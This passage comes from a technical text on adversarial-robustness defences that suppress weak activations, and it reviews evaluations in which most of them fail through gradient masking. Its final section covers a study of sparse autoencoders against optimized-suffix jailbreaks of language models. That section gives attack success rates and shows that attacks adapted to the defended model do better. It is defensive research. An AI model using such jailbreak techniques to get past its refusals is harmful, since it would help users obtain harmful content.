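The first well-known defence of this type chose which activations to keep at random. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, took their inspiration from game theory, where a player can often do better by being unpredictable. Their method needs no retraining. In a layer with m activations hⱼ, it makes r random draws, and each draw picks activation j with probability

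$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

It sets every activation that no draw picked to zero, and divides each survivor by its chance of surviving, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

With as many draws as activations, an activation of average size survives 63% of the time, one three times as large survives 95% of the time, and one a tenth as large survives 9.5% of the time. When that smallest activation survives, the division enlarges it about tenfold, so it counts about as much as an average one and its expected value is unchanged. Dhillon and colleagues point out that pruning would not change a linear model's expected output. They also averaged the network's output over several random passes, which restores much of what any single pass leaves out. The method therefore adds noise to weak activations without reducing their average influence.

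Most of the tests used the one-step gradient attack on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The undefended network's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 66.3% when the attack could change each pixel by one brightness level, and to 56.4% when it could change each pixel by two. The pruned network did better when the allowed changes were small. Dropout, which sets activations to zero regardless of their size, gave little or no benefit.

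They also added the pruning to an adversarially trained network. Standard accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.1%, while robust accuracy stayed about the same at small budgets and was almost eight points higher at budgets of 16 and 32 brightness steps. Gains that appear only at very large budgets under a one-step attack are weak evidence, because a single step is a poor test of how a network behaves that far from the original image.

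Athalye and colleagues soon reported that the method made the network no more robust. They were right, though their test was faulty, and one of them, Nicholas Carlini, later worked with the defence's lead author to correct it. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the original test did not average over several passes. To keep standard accuracy at about 83% without averaging, Athalye and colleagues had used twice as many draws as the defence prescribed, which set fewer activations to zero.

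The 2018 attack failed against the correct version, and the defence kept the accuracy its designers had claimed. At a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the attack produced the targeted wrong answer less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

However, adversarial images made for the *undefended* network, with no knowledge of the defence, made the defended network give the attacker's intended answer 70% of the time. Attacks that used knowledge of the defence should have done at least as well, so their lower success rate suggested gradient masking. The randomness made adversarial images hard to find but did not remove them. Using an attack that accounted for the randomness, Dhillon and Carlini cut the defended network's accuracy to 0.1%.

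RobustBench doesn't accept randomized defences like this one. According to Croce and colleagues, a model must always give the same output for the same image, must generally have non-zero gradients, and must not run an optimization procedure while classifying. They say defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder, though they make an exception for defences with provable guarantees.

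### Keeping only the winners

A defence can mask gradients without using randomness, as k-winners-take-all (2020) does. In each layer, it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It tests the effect of suppressing weak activations more directly than stochastic activation pruning does, because it always removes them.

RobustBench lists a DenseNet-121 with this defence at 79.28% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 18.50%, and a more persistent evaluation lowered it to 7.40%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the same defence had 0.16% accuracy under an evaluation designed for the defence.

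The cause is again gradient masking. A tiny change in the image can change which activations are kept, which makes the output jump. The gradient describes only how the output changes while the same activations are kept, so it misleads an attacker who follows it.

The ResNet-18 result is the most informative, because adversarial training alone would have made that network fairly robust. Two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on the same leaderboard, both without the defence, keep 51% and 52% of their answers under AutoAttack. So k-winners-take-all seems to have made the network less robust. A plausible reason is that adversarial training needs an attack that finds damaging images at every step. If masked gradients make that attack fail, the network trains on images that are hardly adversarial and learns little from them.

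### How MeanSparse works

MeanSparse, from 2024, avoids that problem because it starts from a network that has already finished adversarial training and leaves the weights alone. It adds one operation after the network's activation functions. For each channel c (the set of activations that one filter produces across an image), it uses the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the activations over the training images. It then replaces each activation a with

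$$a' = \begin{cases} \mu_c & \text{if } |a - \mu_c| \le \alpha\,\sigma_c \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

"Weak" here means close to the channel's average, not close to zero. For example, if a ReLU channel's activations have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, setting α = 0.2 changes every value between about 0.28 and 0.52 to 0.40 but leaves zeros unchanged. The resulting activations are sparse only after the mean is subtracted.

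The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to the network's accuracy but carry much of the attacker's perturbation. A larger α removes more of the perturbation but also more of the variation that the network uses, so α has to be small enough to leave standard accuracy nearly intact. The rule would work well in the example with a million patterns. Each pattern's strength has a standard deviation of 0.001 over all images, so α = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.0002, the same cut-off that blocked the spread-out attack.

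But the threshold depends on how much a channel varies, not on how far an attacker can move it. In the Tsipras model, for example, the average of the 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of only about 0.032 across both classes, so α = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.006. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move that average from around +0.03 to around −0.03. MeanSparse leaves both values unchanged because they are outside the range it suppresses.

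### The gains that disappeared

In the first evaluations, MeanSparse raised AutoAttack accuracy by one to three points on some of the most robust networks available, with almost no loss of standard accuracy and no retraining. The gains vanished when later evaluations adapted AutoAttack's two PGD-based attacks to account for the operation MeanSparse adds.

The table compares each network with and without MeanSparse. The ImageNet AutoAttack figure comes from the method's developers, and the others come from RobustBench. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

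| Network | Standard accuracy, without | Standard accuracy, with | Robust accuracy, without | Robust accuracy, with (AutoAttack) | Robust accuracy, with (lowest known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 93.60% | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 93.24% | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 75.13% | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
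| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.92% | 78.80% | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In every row, the network with MeanSparse is less robust than the same network without it. Croce and colleagues list two more pairs with the same pattern. An ImageNet ConvNeXt-L has 58.22% robust accuracy with MeanSparse and 58.48% without it. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-70-16 has 84.33% with it and 84.97% without it. RobustBench attributes the lower CIFAR figures under ℓ∞ attacks to the adapted attacks, but doesn't explain the ImageNet and ℓ2 figures.

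The comparison seems fair to MeanSparse. The original networks contain no such operation, so an adapted attack would have nothing to take into account, and AutoAttack had already run the ordinary versions of both PGD-based attacks on them. Still, five of the six losses are under 0.7 points, and extra attempts on the original networks might find a few more adversarial images too, so it would be reasonable to read those five as no effect. The 2.1-point loss on the RaWideResNet is harder to dismiss.

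A calculation suggests why the operation did so little. Suppose a channel's activations follow a normal distribution and α is 0.2. About 16% of them then fall in the zone where the operation returns a constant. An attacker's small push has no effect on most of these, and their gradient is zero. But an activation near the edge of the zone doesn't move smoothly when the push takes it across. It jumps by 0.2 standard deviations. Across many activations pushed in the same direction, the average change is

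$$\underbrace{84.1\%}_{\text{smooth changes}} + \underbrace{15.6\%}_{\text{jumps}} \approx 99.8\%$$

of what it would be without MeanSparse, before rounding. Nearly all of a small coordinated perturbation gets through. The gradient shows an attacker only the smooth part, so an attack that relies on it does worse than it should. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and a perturbation passes through many layers, so the true figures will differ. The calculation does show how one operation can mask gradients while blocking almost nothing.

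AutoAttack missed the problem even though it includes the gradient-free Square Attack. A search without gradients is usually weaker than a gradient attack that works properly, and here it was too weak to reveal a gap of two or three points. This is why RobustBench invites outside evaluations and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found alongside AutoAttack's figure. One stated reason is to guard against defences that become adapted to AutoAttack.

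Networks with MeanSparse still ranked high on RobustBench in April 2026, but their positions reflect the adversarial training that came before MeanSparse was applied. The same networks ranked higher without it. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet-94-16 was second with MeanSparse and first without it, while the RaWideResNet was seventh with it and fourth without it. On CIFAR-100, a network with MeanSparse was second, directly behind the same network without it.

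### Choosing channels by importance

Two methods from 2021, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing and CIFS, adjust channels according to their estimated relevance to the predicted class rather than the size of their activations. Both add small classifiers inside the network to estimate this relevance, then strengthen some channels and suppress others. Both train the classifiers together with the rest of the network on adversarial images.

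This comes closer to the original proposal than MeanSparse does, because it selects features by their relation to a label. But when the network classifies a new image, it uses the label it predicts, which the attacker is trying to change. If the attack makes the inner classifier mistake a cat for a dog, the network will amplify the mistake by strengthening the channels for dogs and suppressing the evidence for cats. Training on adversarial images should make this less common, but can't rule it out.

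Neither method is among the 99 entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, so there are no standard figures to compare with those for MeanSparse. Given what happened to MeanSparse, confirming any gain of a few points would require an evaluation that attacks the channel selection as well as the final prediction.

### Sparse autoencoders in language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of text, found by computer search, to the request. There is no ε here because the attacker adds words instead of making small changes to pixels.

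*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) tested whether sparse activations make such attacks harder. Sparse autoencoders rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features, and researchers mostly use them to study what a network represents and to separate features in superposition. Saiyed and colleagues inserted one into a middle layer of each of six models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, without changing the models' weights. They passed only the rebuilt activations on to the rest of the model, so whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild was lost.

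The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded in their main, gradient-based test.

| Prompt | Original models | Models with an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 30.9% | 16.0% |
| With text optimized against the original model | 59.4% | 17.5% |
| With text optimized against the model with the autoencoder | 26.8% | 23.2% |

When the attack was designed against the same model it was used on, the autoencoder cut its success rate from 59.4% to 23.2%. Some of that reduction may reflect greater robustness. But the models with autoencoders also complied about half as often when there was no attack, so part of the reduction comes from a general change in their behaviour.

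Some results also suggest that the attack wasn't working. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model with an autoencoder complied with 26.1% of the plain requests, but with only 14.2% after the attacker added text optimized for that very model. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, the figures were 10.1% and 5.5%, so in both cases the attacker would have done better by adding nothing. Of the six models, these two had the lowest attack success rates when the attack targeted the defended model, and they account for much of the average improvement.

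Saiyed and colleagues argue that gradient masking isn't responsible, since gradients pass freely through the autoencoder. But a gradient can exist and still not help an attacker much, as happened with k-winners-take-all. The team measured the attack's progress on two models, and it stalled at a higher loss when the autoencoder was present. This could mean that the autoencoder makes the model more robust, or only that it makes successful attacks harder to find.

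A second attack, which doesn't use gradients, could have separated the two explanations. Its average success rate was 20.4% on the original models and 9.8% on those with autoencoders. However, the harmful request alone succeeded 30.9% of the time, so this attack was worse than no attack even on the original models. On ready-made jailbreak prompts, the benefit depended on how the researchers judged success. The success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automated judge and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. A third, which only looked for refusals, showed no meaningful difference.

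Saiyed and colleagues also varied the sparsity, which is the part of their study most relevant to weak activations. Keeping fewer features active made attacks less successful. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, about 1% of attacks succeeded when the autoencoder used around 11 features at a time, and the share rose steadily to 21% with around 310. On a LLaMA model, the share also rose with more active features, but only from 0.5% to 2.3%.

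Those figures come only from transferred attacks, which the researchers optimized against the original model and then tried on the model with the autoencoder. Such an attack is tuned to the original model's exact behaviour, so almost any change to the model might break it. A sparser autoencoder changes the model more because it rebuilds the activations less completely. The effect of the autoencoder's position fits this explanation. On the same Gemma model, fewer than 1% of transferred attacks succeeded with the autoencoder at layer 5, where it affects nearly all later processing, compared with 51% at layer 35.

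An attacker who knows about the autoencoder would optimize against the modified model instead. In the main test on the Gemma model, this raised the success rate from 9.2% to 38.1%. Repeating this attack at each level of sparsity would show whether sparser activations make a model harder to attack or only harder to attack with text optimized for a different model.
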